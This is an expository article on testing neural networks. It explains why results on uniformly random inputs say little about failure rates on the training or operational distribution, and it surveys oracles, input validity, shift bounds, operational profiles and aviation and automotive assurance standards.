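# Testing neural networks on the training distribution and on random inputs

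## Background: the inputs on which a trained network is defined

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the input list holds the brightness of each pixel and the output list holds a score for each possible label. Testing a network means running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. The choice of inputs heavily affects what a test can reveal, because a network accepts far more inputs than it was trained to handle.

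A network's input space is the set of all inputs it accepts. MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, consists of greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255. A network built for MNIST therefore accepts 256^784 different images, a number with 1,889 digits. Nearly all of them look like television static. Riccio and Tonella (2022) point out in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* that the images that matter for a task are a tiny portion of the possible pixel combinations. A program that searches the input space for test cases can easily produce images outside that portion.

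### Training by examples

Developers train a neural network *N* on a collection of examples rather than writing down a rule for, say, telling a 5 from a 6. Each example pairs an input *x* with the desired output *y*. They run *N* on an example, measure how far *N*(*x*) is from *y*, change the parameters slightly to shrink the difference, and repeat this over the whole collection many times.

The examples stand in for a larger population. In theory they are random draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, which for MNIST would cover all the digit images that the same sort of collecting might have produced. A network generalises if it is also accurate on new draws from that distribution. Developers usually estimate this by keeping some labelled examples out of training and measuring accuracy on them. Since those examples come from the same source as the rest, a high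 score is evidence about that source and not about the remainder of the input space. (The inputs that a system receives in use follow a distribution of their own, the operational distribution, which may or may not resemble the training distribution.)

### The target as a partial function

A partial function from *X* to *Y* has values for only some members of *X*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) formally defines it as an ordinary function on a subset *X*′ of *X*. For example, the square root is a partial function on the real numbers, since −4 has no real square root.

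Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, define a neural network *N* as an approximation of a partial target function *f*: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ, where *n* and *m* are the lengths of the input and output lists. The target has values only on the data distribution *D*, which they treat as a subset of ℝⁿ. They consider the network's behaviour undefined for any input outside *D*, and add that *D* is typically an infinitesimal part of ℝⁿ (|*D*|/|ℝⁿ| ≈ 0).

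"Undefined" here means that the task specifies no correct output for inputs outside *D*. The network itself is a total function, so it still returns *m* numbers for every list of *n* numbers, including static. Treating *D* as a set is also a simplification, because a probability distribution often thins out gradually and someone has to choose where it ends.

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, give the matching goal of training, which in the same notation is

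Pr( *N*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) | *x* valid ) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ε is the error rate that the developer will tolerate. The bar means "given that", so the inequality constrains the network only on valid inputs. If two networks agree on every valid image and disagree on every other image in the input space, either both meet the goal or neither does, and no valid training example gives a reason to prefer one. Even on valid inputs, a network could meet the goal with ε = 0.01 while failing on every image of a rare kind that made up half a percent of the valid images, provided it did well on the others.

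### A small case: fitting *x*²

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) illustrate the missing constraint with a one-dimensional experiment in *Exactness at Inference*. They trained three small networks to compute *x*² from examples with *x* between −3 and 3. The networks differed in their activation function, the simple curve that each unit applies to its incoming signal. All three fitted the parabola almost exactly within that range and departed from it immediately outside.

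How the networks departed from the parabola depended on their activation function. A ReLU unit is flat up to a threshold and a straight line after it, so a ReLU network continues in a straight line from where the data stopped. With a slope of about 6 at the edge of the data, it computes roughly 6*x* − 9, which at *x* = 6 gives 27 instead of 36. The network with sigmoid units, which flatten at both ends, levelled off near 20 on one side and near 23 on the other. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is standard in the transformer networks behind language models, tracked the parabola best over the plotted range. Much further out, at *x* = 200, a GELU network returned about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

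None of the three networks indicated when an input was outside its training range. Rocha and colleagues write, "The Neural Network does not fail to answer." The network performs the same operation on inputs outside the training range as on those inside it.

An output outside the training distribution can still be right. A ReLU network trained on |*x*| over an interval that includes the corner at zero extrapolates with almost no error, because both |*x*| and the network's function are made of straight pieces. Some networks' outputs also stay bounded. A classifier's scores usually can't grow without bound because they have to add up to one, and Rocha and colleagues cite a finding by Kang and colleagues that networks with high-dimensional inputs tend to drift towards a constant output, close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. Rocha and colleagues consider this drift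 in some respects more dangerous than unbounded growth, since a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. Calling an output "undefined" therefore means that training gives no general reason to expect it to be right, and that its correctness depends on whether the target happens to suit the network's form.

### Code that checks its input, and a network that does not

Ordinary software also receives inputs it can't use, but it checks for them. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a square root routine, which should raise an error when given a negative number. They contrast it with a network that classifies pictures of animals, which labels a picture of a car as an animal and raises no error. The network's input only has to be in the right format, such as having the right number of pixels.

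Dola and colleagues set out the difference more formally. A traditional component has a specification *S*: ℝⁿ → ℝᵐ ∪ {*e*}, where *e* is the error behaviour that the designers intend for invalid inputs. The code then has a simple structure:

```
if valid(i):
    return logic(i)
else:
    return error(i)
```

Because of *e*, this specification gives every input a correct response, even if that response is a refusal. Random numbers are therefore a fair test of the square root routine. Half of them may be negative, and the routine has a bug if it fails to catch those. The tester can also examine the check for negative inputs separately from the square root calculation.

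A network has no such division between checking an input and processing it. Valid and invalid inputs pass through largely the same layers of connected units, and the network's outputs rarely include anything that corresponds to *e*. A developer could add an output for "not an animal" and train the network to use it, but Dola and colleagues observe that even then the network's structure would not enforce the division. The training would also require examples of everything that is not an animal, which are hard to collect.

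The comparison is slightly too favorable to ordinary code, since many real programs skip the check. But a programmer who wants a square root function to check for negative inputs can do it in one line, because "negative" is easy to express in code. It is hard to write code that checks whether an input is a picture of an animal, which is why the developer used a neural network.

### The oracle

Software engineers call whatever a tester checks an output against an oracle. Barr and colleagues, who trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978, define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour of the system under test. Formally, they define the oracle as a partial function from the record of a test to true or false, so it may be undefined for some tests.

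For an ordinary program, the oracle may be a written specification or an earlier version of the program. Sometimes a crash is enough, since it almost always indicates a fault. When nothing else is available, a person has to judge the output. Neural networks generally have no specification beyond their training examples. Crashes also reveal little about them, because a network produces a well-formed list of scores for an image of static just as it does for an image of a digit.

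Testers of networks therefore rely on substitutes. The best is a label that a person has already attached to the input, but newly made inputs have no labels. Many test generators, programs that make new test inputs, change a labelled image slightly and assume that its label still applies. Riccio and Tonella had people look at the changed images and found that the old label does not always apply. Another substitute is to run several systems built for the same task on one input and treat disagreement as a sign of error. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) calls these pseudo-oracles and notes that separately built systems can make the same mistake.

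Another network can also act as the judge. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images. It alters the image, the question or both, and looks for answers that no longer match the reference. A mismatch alone does not count as a failure, since a reworded question may have a different right answer. A second vision-language model therefore checks, without access to the output, whether the altered input is valid and keeps its expected answer, and only then judges the output. It confirmed 81.7% of the candidate failures. People who labelled a sample of the confirmed failures agreed with 88.8% to 94.6% of them, depending on the experiment. The judge is accurate enough to be useful, but people would reject up to about one in nine of the failures it reports.

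The order of the two checks matters beyond this one tool. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) defines an inference error as a deviation between a model's output and the expected outcome for the input. A picture of a car has no expected outcome in a task whose only labels are animals. "Cat" is a useless output for it, but "dog" would be no better, so an oracle for the task cannot judge whether the output is an error.

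### Two meanings of "valid"

An input is valid if the task defines a correct output for it. Researchers have two ways of deciding whether an input is valid. Dola and colleagues fit a statistical model to the training data and accept an input if the model assigns it a high enough probability. Riccio and Tonella ask domain experts, and accept an input if an expert can confidently give it one of the task's labels.

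The statistical model is often a variational autoencoder (VAE), which *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes as two coupled models, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an input *x* and returns a mean and a spread for each of a small number of dimensions. These define a bell-shaped distribution *q*(*z*|*x*) over short codes *z*, and the space of codes is called the latent space. The decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution and returns a probability distribution *p*(*x*|*z*) over full-sized inputs. Training adjusts both networks to increase the average of log *p*(*x*|*z*) over the drawn codes minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *q*(*z*|*x*) from *p*(*z*), a fixed distribution that is usually a standard bell curve in every dimension. The average is high when the decoder rebuilds the training inputs well. Subtracting the divergence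 keeps the codes in the region where later random draws from *p*(*z*) will fall. The whole quantity is called the "evidence lower bound" because it never exceeds log *p*(*x*), the log-probability that the model assigns to the input. Once trained, the decoder can turn random codes into new inputs that resemble the training data. The encoder and decoder together can also be used to check whether an existing input resembles the training data, because a VAE tends to rebuild such inputs accurately and others poorly.

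Riccio and Tonella found that VAE-based checks sometimes reject images that people accept and accept images that people reject. Every MNIST digit sits on a black background. Some test generators produced digits on backgrounds that were not completely black, and the checks often rejected these even though people read them easily. With ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs, the checks accepted some generated images that people saw as incoherent patchworks. The VAE could rebuild these images because the patches had textures and edges like those in the training photographs. Overall, the automated checks matched human judgement 78% of the time. In *DeepNaqqal*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) conclude that such checks often detect whether an input resembles the training data rather than whether it belongs to the task.

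This distinction affects how to interpret a failed test. Suppose a network labels a 5 on a grey background as a 3. Under the definition of Toledo and colleagues, the image may well lie outside *D*, in which case the output was undefined and the result is not a failure of training. To a person, the image is plainly a 5 and the network made a mistake. A correct output can exist even when training gave no grounds to expect the network to produce it.

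People apply different standards when they judge whether a test input is valid. For *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), Ghobari, Amini and colleagues worked with a company that looks for anomalies in photographs of power-grid equipment. To prepare for Canadian winters, the company adds synthetic snow to pictures taken in South Korea. The paper shows one such picture that experts would accept and two that count as invalid. In one of the invalid pictures, the snow hides so much that even an expert could not find an anomaly, so the picture fails on recognisability. In the other, the snowflakes are added in a way that makes no sense, which is more a problem of realism. Riccio and Tonella leave realism out of their definition, so a digitally altered dog may look extremely unrealistic and still be valid if it is recognisable as an animal. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based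 Test Case Generation* (2026) is stricter and treats cartoon-like images as arguably invalid even when the object in them is identifiable. A count of "valid" tests is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether a person or a model judged them and, if it was a person, what question they were asked.

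## Why results on random inputs mislead

A report that a network failed on 2% of its tests is incomplete without an account of how the tester chose the inputs. Suppose the tester draws them from a probability distribution *Q*. Let ℓ(*x*) be 1 if the oracle judges the output *N*(*x*) to be wrong and 0 if it judges the output to be right. The failure rate under *Q* is the expected value of ℓ:

R(Q) = E[ ℓ(*x*) | *x* drawn from Q ] = Pr( *N*(*x*) is wrong | *x* drawn from Q )

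*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) defines a classifier's error in the same way and labels each error with its distribution. One of its examples is a spam filter trained on current users' email. The filter's error rate may be different for a new user, even one who agrees with the current users about what spam is, because the new user receives different mail.

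A network's measured failure rate can change greatly with the range of inputs tested. Rocha and colleagues trained a ReLU network to compute *x*² on inputs from −3 to 3. Outside that range, its error is about (|*x*| − 3)², which is more than 1 once |*x*| passes 4. If an error of more than 1 counts as a failure, the same network fails on about 0% of inputs spread evenly between −3 and 3, 33% of those between −6 and 6, and 98% of those between −200 and 200.

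### Two meanings of "random testing"

Software engineers use "random testing" for two different procedures. In uniform testing, every possible input is equally likely to be chosen. In operational testing, the tester draws inputs as often as they would occur in use, so *Q* is the operational distribution. Chen, Kuo and Liu write in *Application of a Failure Driven Test Profile in Random Testing* that testers who assess reliability sample from an operational profile, a description of how often users will supply each kind of input, while testers who are looking for bugs often sample uniformly. Testers looking for bugs don't need the operational distribution, because any failing input helps to locate a fault, however rarely users would supply it, but those estimating reliability need to know how often failures will happen.

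Hamlet (1985), in *Release Testing for Probable Correctness*, explained why the uniform distribution is a poor substitute for the operational one. In a very large input space, uniform draws are unlikely to include even one input that could occur in use. A radar program receives highly structured signals, and almost all possible inputs lack that structure. Payroll records have regularities within and between fields that random data does not have. Hamlet suggested testing on live radar signals and old payroll files, much as machine learning developers test on labelled examples held out of training.

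Hamlet also had doubts about operational testing. Often nobody knows the operational distribution, and some programs consist of so many unrelated special cases that good results on common inputs are no evidence about rare ones. Software often passes tests that closely copy its working environment and then fails badly on live data. The point about special cases is probably weaker for networks, which process all inputs with the same parameters, but it still applies to rare kinds of image.

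Hamlet proposed estimating the probability that a program has no failing inputs. A program can be "probably correct" in this sense, which is a different claim from being unlikely to fail in use. Hamlet hoped to support the claim of probable correctness by drawing inputs independently and observing no failures, without an operational distribution. A network's target is a partial function, so "no failing inputs" only has meaning over the valid inputs, and the tester still needs a way to draw those.

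Uniform sampling is easier to defend within a small region of the input space than across all of it. In partition testing, a tester divides the space into parts and samples each one. Hamlet reports a calculation by Duran and Ntafos in which partition testing did about as well as sampling the whole space at random, though Hamlet found their many assumptions hard to evaluate. Hamlet and Taylor (1990) think it is appropriate to sample uniformly within each part, because any reason to favour some members would also be a reason to divide the part further. Dividing the space is difficult for images, because a tester who wanted "pictures of a 5" as one part would first have to find them among images of static.

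### What a uniform random image looks like

A program can draw uniformly from the roughly 10^1888 possible MNIST-sized images by picking each of the 784 pixels independently and uniformly from the integers 0 to 255. Each pixel has a mean of 127.5 and a standard deviation of √((256² − 1)/12) ≈ 73.9. Averaging over the whole image divides the standard deviation by √784 = 28, so the mean brightness of a uniform image has a standard deviation of about 2.6. Nearly all uniform images therefore have a mean brightness between 120 and 135.

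MNIST digits have black backgrounds, so their mean brightness is about 33, roughly 36 standard deviations below the average for images with uniformly random pixels. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its mean. By this bound, the probability that a uniform image is as dark as an average digit is below 10^-90.

Even a dark enough image would almost certainly not be a digit, because its pixels would also have to form strokes. Nobody knows how many possible images are readable digits, but even if there were 10^1000 of them, a uniform draw would produce one with probability 10^-888. A computer that had tested a billion random images a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^27, and almost certainly none would have been a digit.

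Suppose, much more generously, that valid inputs fill a millionth of the input space. The chance that 10,000 uniform random tests include at least one valid input is then 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^10,000, or about 1%. In the other 99% of runs, the tester never sees how the network behaves on a valid input. The tester would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of including even one.

### False alarms and false reassurance

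Let *U* be the uniform distribution over the input space and *v* the valid share of that space. The uniform failure rate has two parts:

R(U) = *v* · R(valid) + (1 − *v*) · *A*

The failure rate on uniformly drawn inputs is *v*·R(valid) + (1 − *v*)·*A*, where *v* is the fraction of those inputs that are valid, R(valid) is the failure rate on the valid ones, and *A* is the rate at which the tester's check reports a failure on the invalid ones. If *v* is a millionth, the first term is at most a millionth, so a network that is right on every valid input can have almost the same uniform failure rate as one that is wrong on all of them. Nearly all of the measured rate comes from *A*, which doesn't measure errors because the task defines no right answers for invalid inputs.

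*A* can be close to 1. Suppose a tester has two separately trained digit classifiers and treats disagreement between them as a failure. Neither was trained on static, so they may disagree about most of it, and the tester ends up with thousands of reported failures, none of which is an error on the task. Toledo and colleagues call faults on inputs outside the data distribution false reports, and point out that engineers can waste effort sorting, diagnosing and trying to fix them. The usual fix, retraining on the failed inputs with the right labels, isn't possible here because static has no right label.

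*A* can also be close to 0. As Rocha and colleagues noted, the outputs of some networks approach a constant far from their training data. If both classifiers label all static as an 8, they agree on every uniform test, so the tester sees 10,000 passes even though the classifiers could still misread every handwritten 5. Other substitute checks are even easier to pass. A network that labels every input an 8 would pass both a check that the output is a list of ten finite scores that add up to one and a check that the label stays the same after a little added noise.

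### Bounds that link two distributions

Test results under one distribution sometimes support a conclusion about another. Let *P* be the distribution of interest, such as the operational distribution, and *Q* the distribution the tester can sample from. Assume that the right answer for a given input is the same under both distributions. Statisticians call a change from *Q* to *P* covariate shift when this assumption holds.

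One bound uses the total variation distance TV(P, Q), which is the largest value of |P(*B*) − Q(*B*)| over all sets *B* of inputs. The inputs on which the network fails form one such set. Its probability is R(P) under *P* and R(Q) under *Q*, so

|R(P) − R(Q)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The distance lies between 0 and 1. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) states that it reaches 1 exactly when the distributions are mutually singular, meaning that some set of inputs has all the probability under one and none under the other. If the distance is 0.02 and the network fails on 1% of inputs from *Q*, it fails on at most 3% of inputs from *P*. In the example where valid inputs fill a millionth of the space, they have probability 1 under *P* and 0.000001 under *U*, so the distance is at least 0.999999. Adding that to a measured failure rate gives an upper limit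 of practically 100%, which is uninformative.

Ben-David and colleagues prove a related bound that also allows the correct labels to differ between the distributions, but they explain why it has limited practical use. Nobody can estimate the distance accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. The distance also counts every possible set, including many on which no classifier of the relevant kind would fail. Their alternative distance counts only the sets that a chosen class of classifiers can pick out. A tester can approximate it by training a classifier to distinguish inputs from *P* and *Q*.

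This helps when the distributions overlap, as two users' email probably does, but not when comparing uniformly random images with handwritten digits. Checking only whether mean brightness is above 115 would separate those almost perfectly, so this measure is also close to its maximum.

The other bound uses the density ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), the probability of an input under *P* divided by its probability under *Q*. *Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) calls this ratio a central quantity in the study of covariate shift. Let κ be its largest value. Then

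R(P) = Σ *p*(*x*) ℓ(*x*) = Σ [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*) ℓ(*x*) ≤ κ Σ *q*(*x*) ℓ(*x*) = κ R(Q)

*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) assumes a limit of this kind, *B*, and notes that the two distributions are the same when *B* = 1. It also calls a uniform limit on the ratio a stringent condition.

*Compositionality in Time Series* (2025) applies the relation between density ratios and expected losses to synthetic hospital records. The researchers trained a forecasting model on real intensive-care data and compared its error on real and synthetic test records. On synthetic records made by swapping segments between similar contexts, the error was 0.96 to 1.00 times the error on real records. On randomly mixed records, it was about 1.4 times the error on real records. If the density ratio were near 1 everywhere, the error ratio would also be near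 1, but two quite different distributions can give a model the same average error. An error ratio near 1 is therefore only weak evidence that the distributions match.

For uniform testing, κ is very large. If valid inputs fill a millionth of the space, κ is 10^6 when *P* spreads evenly over them and larger otherwise. Even in the even case, to show that R(P) is below 10^-3 by this route, the tester has to show that R(U) is below 10^-9. By the usual rule for failure-free tests, that takes about 3 × 10^9 uniform tests without a failure for 95% confidence. About 3,000 tests drawn from *P* without a failure would support the same conclusion. Only about 3,000 of the three billion uniform tests land on valid inputs, and those tests provide all of the relevant evidence. The tester also has to make sure that the check doesn't report a failure on any of the invalid inputs.

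If *P* includes inputs that *Q* never produces, κ is infinite. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that a tester may then have no consistent way to estimate the failure rate under *P* without further assumptions. For example, a tester can't determine how often a network fails on photographs taken at night from its results on daytime photographs alone, however many there are.

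A tester who knows the density ratio can also use it to correct each result instead of relying on the worst case. The corrected estimate is the average of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] ℓ(*x*) over the tests, and its expected value is exactly R(P) if *Q* covers everything in *P*. But the ratio is usually unknown, and *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites evidence that the correction can be fragile and highly variable even when the shift seems minor.

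With uniform tests, the corrected estimate varies enormously between runs. If one input in a million is valid and the tester runs 10,000 tests, the estimate is zero in at least 99% of runs. A run that contains any valid inputs usually contains only one, which has a weight of 10^6. If the network fails on that input, the estimated failure rate is 10^6/10^4 = 100, or 10,000%.

### Requirements that apply to every input

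Some requirements apply to every input, valid or not. A network should not crash, take an hour to respond or return something that isn't a number, whatever image it receives. For these requirements, ℓ has a clear value on the whole input space, so a single failure on static shows that the network has a real fault. Finding no failures on random inputs is much weaker evidence that the network has no such fault.

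In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) demonstrated this with numerical errors. A fuzzer feeds large numbers of altered inputs to a program to test it. TensorFuzz is a coverage-guided fuzzer, which keeps an altered input for further changes if it puts the network into a state unlike earlier ones. They trained an MNIST classifier with a deliberately unsafe calculation in its loss function, which measures how wrong the predictions are during training. The classifier reached 98% validation accuracy, and no MNIST image triggered a numerical error.

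In ten runs of 100,000 samples each, random search without TensorFuzz's guidance found no input that produced a non-finite value. By the rule for failure-free tests, those million passes imply that fewer than about three in a million of the inputs this search generates would trigger the error. But such inputs existed, and TensorFuzz found one in each of its ten runs. Odena and Goodfellow planted the fault, so the experiment doesn't indicate how common such faults are in ordinary networks.

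In another experiment, TensorFuzz looked for disagreements between a classifier that used 32-bit numbers and a copy reduced to 16 bits, as developers do to save memory and computing time. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz then altered test images by at most 0.4 per pixel, on the network's input scale, and found disagreements for about 70% of the images it tried, while random search with the same number of changes found none.

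Odena and Goodfellow kept the changes small because this experiment needed valid inputs. They expressed little interest in disagreements on "out-of-domain garbage data with no true class". They assumed that nearly all the altered images kept a clear class, but Riccio and Tonella later found that this assumption does not always hold for generated tests. Researchers are still developing fuzzers for networks, as in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

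### Property testing and its distributions

In property testing, a problem from theoretical computer science, an algorithm examines a small part of an object and decides whether the object has some property or is far from having it. Some theorems in this field allow conclusions about neural networks from surprisingly few observations. Whether these results apply to a network in use depends on the distribution that defines "far".

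In *Testing Problems with Sub-Learning Sample Complexity*, Kearns and Ron (1998) asked how many labelled examples it takes to tell whether a simple function could have produced the labels. They first consider a function that divides the interval from 0 to 1 into at most *s* stretches, labelled alternately 0 and 1. Learning this function takes a number of examples proportional to *s*. Their test divides the interval into somewhat more than *s* equal cells and compares the labels of pairs of examples that share a cell. If the function has few stretches, most of these pairs have matching labels. About √*s* random examples are enough to produce such pairs, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday.

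Kearns and Ron extend the idea to decision trees, which classify an input by a series of comparisons, and to a special class of neural networks. The number of examples again grows roughly with √*s*, where *s* is the size of the tree or the number of hidden units.

These results assume that the inputs are uniformly distributed on [0, 1]^*d* and that the number of dimensions *d* is constant. They depend exponentially on *d*. For trees, the theorem guarantees rejection only if the function is far from every tree of size 2^(*d*+1)(2*s*)^(1+1/*C*), where *C* is a constant that the tester chooses. For an MNIST image, *d* is 784, and the factor 2^785 alone is about 10^236. The test also doesn't check whether the labels are correct, only whether a function of limited size comes close to reproducing them.

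Czumaj and Sohler (2025), in *Property Testing of Computational Networks*, test a network by reading some of its weights, the parameters on the connections between its units. Their networks take a string of *n* zeros and ones and return 0 or 1. They call a network (ε, δ)-far from a function if no change to a fraction ε of its weights makes it match the function on all but a fraction δ of the 2^*n* inputs. Their main example is the function that always returns 0. Deciding exactly whether a network computes this function is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. But for networks with one hidden layer, they can distinguish those that compute the function from those that are far from it by reading a number of weights that doesn't grow with the network. They extend the result to networks with several layers and outputs.

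The fraction δ counts every input equally, so "far" refers to the uniform distribution. Under this definition, networks that behave differently in use can be hard to tell apart. Czumaj and Sohler prove that, unless ε or δ is very small, every one-hidden-layer network of the kind they study is close either to the function that always returns 0 or to the OR function, which returns 1 unless all its inputs are 0. Both functions are monotone, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. A monotonicity test can therefore accept every such network without reading any weights and still meet the formal definition of a valid test.

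They also construct a network for which testing on uniformly random inputs fails. Its output depends on two groups of input bits, A and B, and B has twice as many members as A. The network returns 1 only if the number of ones in A is more than twice the number in B. In a uniform draw, about half the bits in each group are ones, so B normally has about twice as many ones as A and the network returns 0. If A has 1,000 members, the probability that the network returns 1 is below 10^-54.

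A tester who ran this network on uniformly random inputs would conclude that it always returns 0. For large networks of this form, the test that reads the weights has a high probability of correctly rejecting that conclusion. If the inputs the network received in use usually had most of group A switched on and most of group B switched off, it would usually return 1.

Czumaj and Sohler also replace the uniform distribution with an arbitrary, unknown one. Their algorithm may then read the network's weights and individual bits of inputs drawn from that distribution. Even for the function that always returns 0, they prove that any such test needs at least on the order of *n*^(1−1/*k*) queries, for every constant *k* greater than 1. For large *k*, this is nearly proportional to *n*, the number of input bits, so the number of queries can't be independent of the network's size. The short tests are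 proven for the uniform distribution, and a developer can't cite them as evidence about a digit classifier's error rate on handwriting.

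## Stating the input distribution and bounding the failure rate

An assurance claim is a statement, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a particular use. It must first name the inputs it covers. For example, one checkable claim is that, with 95% confidence, a network will misread fewer than one in a thousand of the road signs that cameras on a particular fleet of delivery vans photograph next year.

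The claim also has to define what counts as one trial. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a scenario, which is one set of conditions and goals, from the inputs the network receives during it. A van driving past a sign is one scenario, during which its camera may take 30 photographs. If the network misreads one of them, it has failed on about 3% of its inputs, but the van may still act correctly if its software uses the most common reading.

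### Training distribution, test set and operational distribution

Suppose the developer of the sign reader bought photographs from a mapping company whose cars drove mostly on dry summer days. The held-out test set, perhaps 10,000 of those photographs picked at random, is a sample from the training distribution. The operational distribution is different, because the vans will also take photographs on winter mornings with water on the lens.

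The test score therefore estimates the failure rate on the vans only to the extent that the two distributions match, and a larger test set from the mapping company won't reduce the difference between them.

John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories set out a method for describing the operational distribution of ordinary software in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). Musa's operational profile lists the separate operations a system performs and the probability of each. He built it in stages, from customer types to user types, then to system modes, functions and finally operations. Testers can then divide their tests among the operations in proportion to use.

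A profile for the sign reader might have four entries: dry days (70% of the photographs), wet days (20%), dry nights (7%) and wet nights (3%). The developer could estimate these shares from delivery schedules and weather records before any van has a camera. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about a self-driving car tested in Palo Alto but intended for Seattle. Its developers can use weather records for the two cities to get some idea of how conditions will differ, without recording or labeling any images.

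Profiles are less complete for networks than for ordinary software. "Wet night" covers a huge number of possible photographs, and the 3% doesn't indicate which are common. The tester still needs real photographs from wet nights, or a simulator that someone has compared with them.

### The operational design domain

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers design a system for. The definition in J3016, SAE International's standard for driving automation, includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and on which traffic or road features must be present or absent (quoted in Ryan and McDermid, 2024, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*). The sign reader's ODD might be paved roads in Germany, by day or night, in any weather except snow.

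An operational design domain (ODD) limits the conditions a system may operate in but doesn't give the probability of each condition. Two fleets could operate within the same ODD, one driving mostly by day and the other mostly by night, and the same network would have a different failure rate in each. Engineers can use the ODD to decide which conditions they must test, but they need an operational profile, which gives those probabilities, to turn the results into a failure rate.

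In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain and reserves "ODD" for the more detailed conditions of the machine-learning part. The ODD can add parameters that matter only to that part, such as camera contrast or blur from vibration. Its ranges can be narrower than the system's, for example if the network performs well enough only in better weather. Occasionally they are wider, because training on a wider range can improve performance. The permitted range of one parameter may also depend on the value of another, so a list of separate minimums and maximums can describe the domain wrongly.

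In practice these descriptions often have gaps. Hallerbach (2026) attributes the gaps to the difficulty of describing complex real environments in advance, as engineers usually do early in development, using expert knowledge and standards. Hallerbach proposes deriving the ODD afterwards from collected data. That should catch conditions the experts forgot, though it can't include any that were absent from the data.

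Ryan and McDermid have a more basic objection. People write an ODD in terms of weather, road layouts and other road users, while a network processes arrays of numbers, and the conditions that people find difficult may not be the ones that cause the network to fail. Their paper shows a building with street art that an object detector labelled as a bus, a case that no sensible ODD would have included. They think testers who rely too heavily on the human description will become falsely confident, and propose probing the network to find the domain in which it works, though they are unsure how feasible that is. The human description is still needed to state where the system will operate, but their objection is a reason to doubt that the failure rate is uniform within a category such as "dry day".

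### What current standards require

In March 2024, EASA published Issue 02, its guidance for systems that assist people or work with them. Developers should define the parameters of the operational design domain and trace them to the system's operational domain. They should also write requirements for the completeness and representativeness of the data and the independence of the training, validation and test sets. Representativeness includes the variety of users, such as their accents if the system processes speech. For less critical applications, EASA might accept some overlap between the test set and the other data.

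The guidance is still changing. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. The agency is also writing formal rules. In November 2025 it proposed what it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act (NPA 2025-07). The comment period closed in March 2026, but the proposal was still awaiting the agency's responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal was to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, according to the same article.

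In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) said AI assurance includes evidence that a system works "safely and reliably within its declared operational domain". It suggested that authorities ask applicants where that domain ends, what the system should not be used for, and how they will detect changes in the data after deployment.

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are writing a joint aviation standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after a first ballot that drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue is to cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Cofer's *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) outlined the process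 earlier and described data that is "complete and representative relative to ODD" (the operational design domain). Developers would then check the trained network on inputs between the training examples, on small changes to those examples and on inputs near the edge of the ODD.

The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), circulated in December 2025, covers statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks in general. It requires organisations to document the intended domain of use and to cover as much of it as possible with "complete and representative" data. They must set pass thresholds before testing. Once the network is in operation, they must regularly collect data that represents its use and test the network against the same thresholds.

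The draft treats a change in the proportions of familiar inputs as a problem of out-of-distribution robustness. In its example, a German speech recogniser is intended for equal numbers of male and female speakers. If 80% of the actual speakers are male, the observed performance may differ. No single recording is unusual, so a program that checks recordings one at a time would not detect the change.

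ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. According to the safety certification company exida (2025), the standard's requirements include that developers identify insufficiencies in their data, set requirements for datasets, analyse the datasets for safety and verify them. exida says it can be unclear how to meet these requirements, and recommends finding the factors that affect the model's behaviour and checking that the training and test sets cover the full range of those factors. Similarly, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2025) wants clinical evaluation to use datasets that represent the intended patient population.

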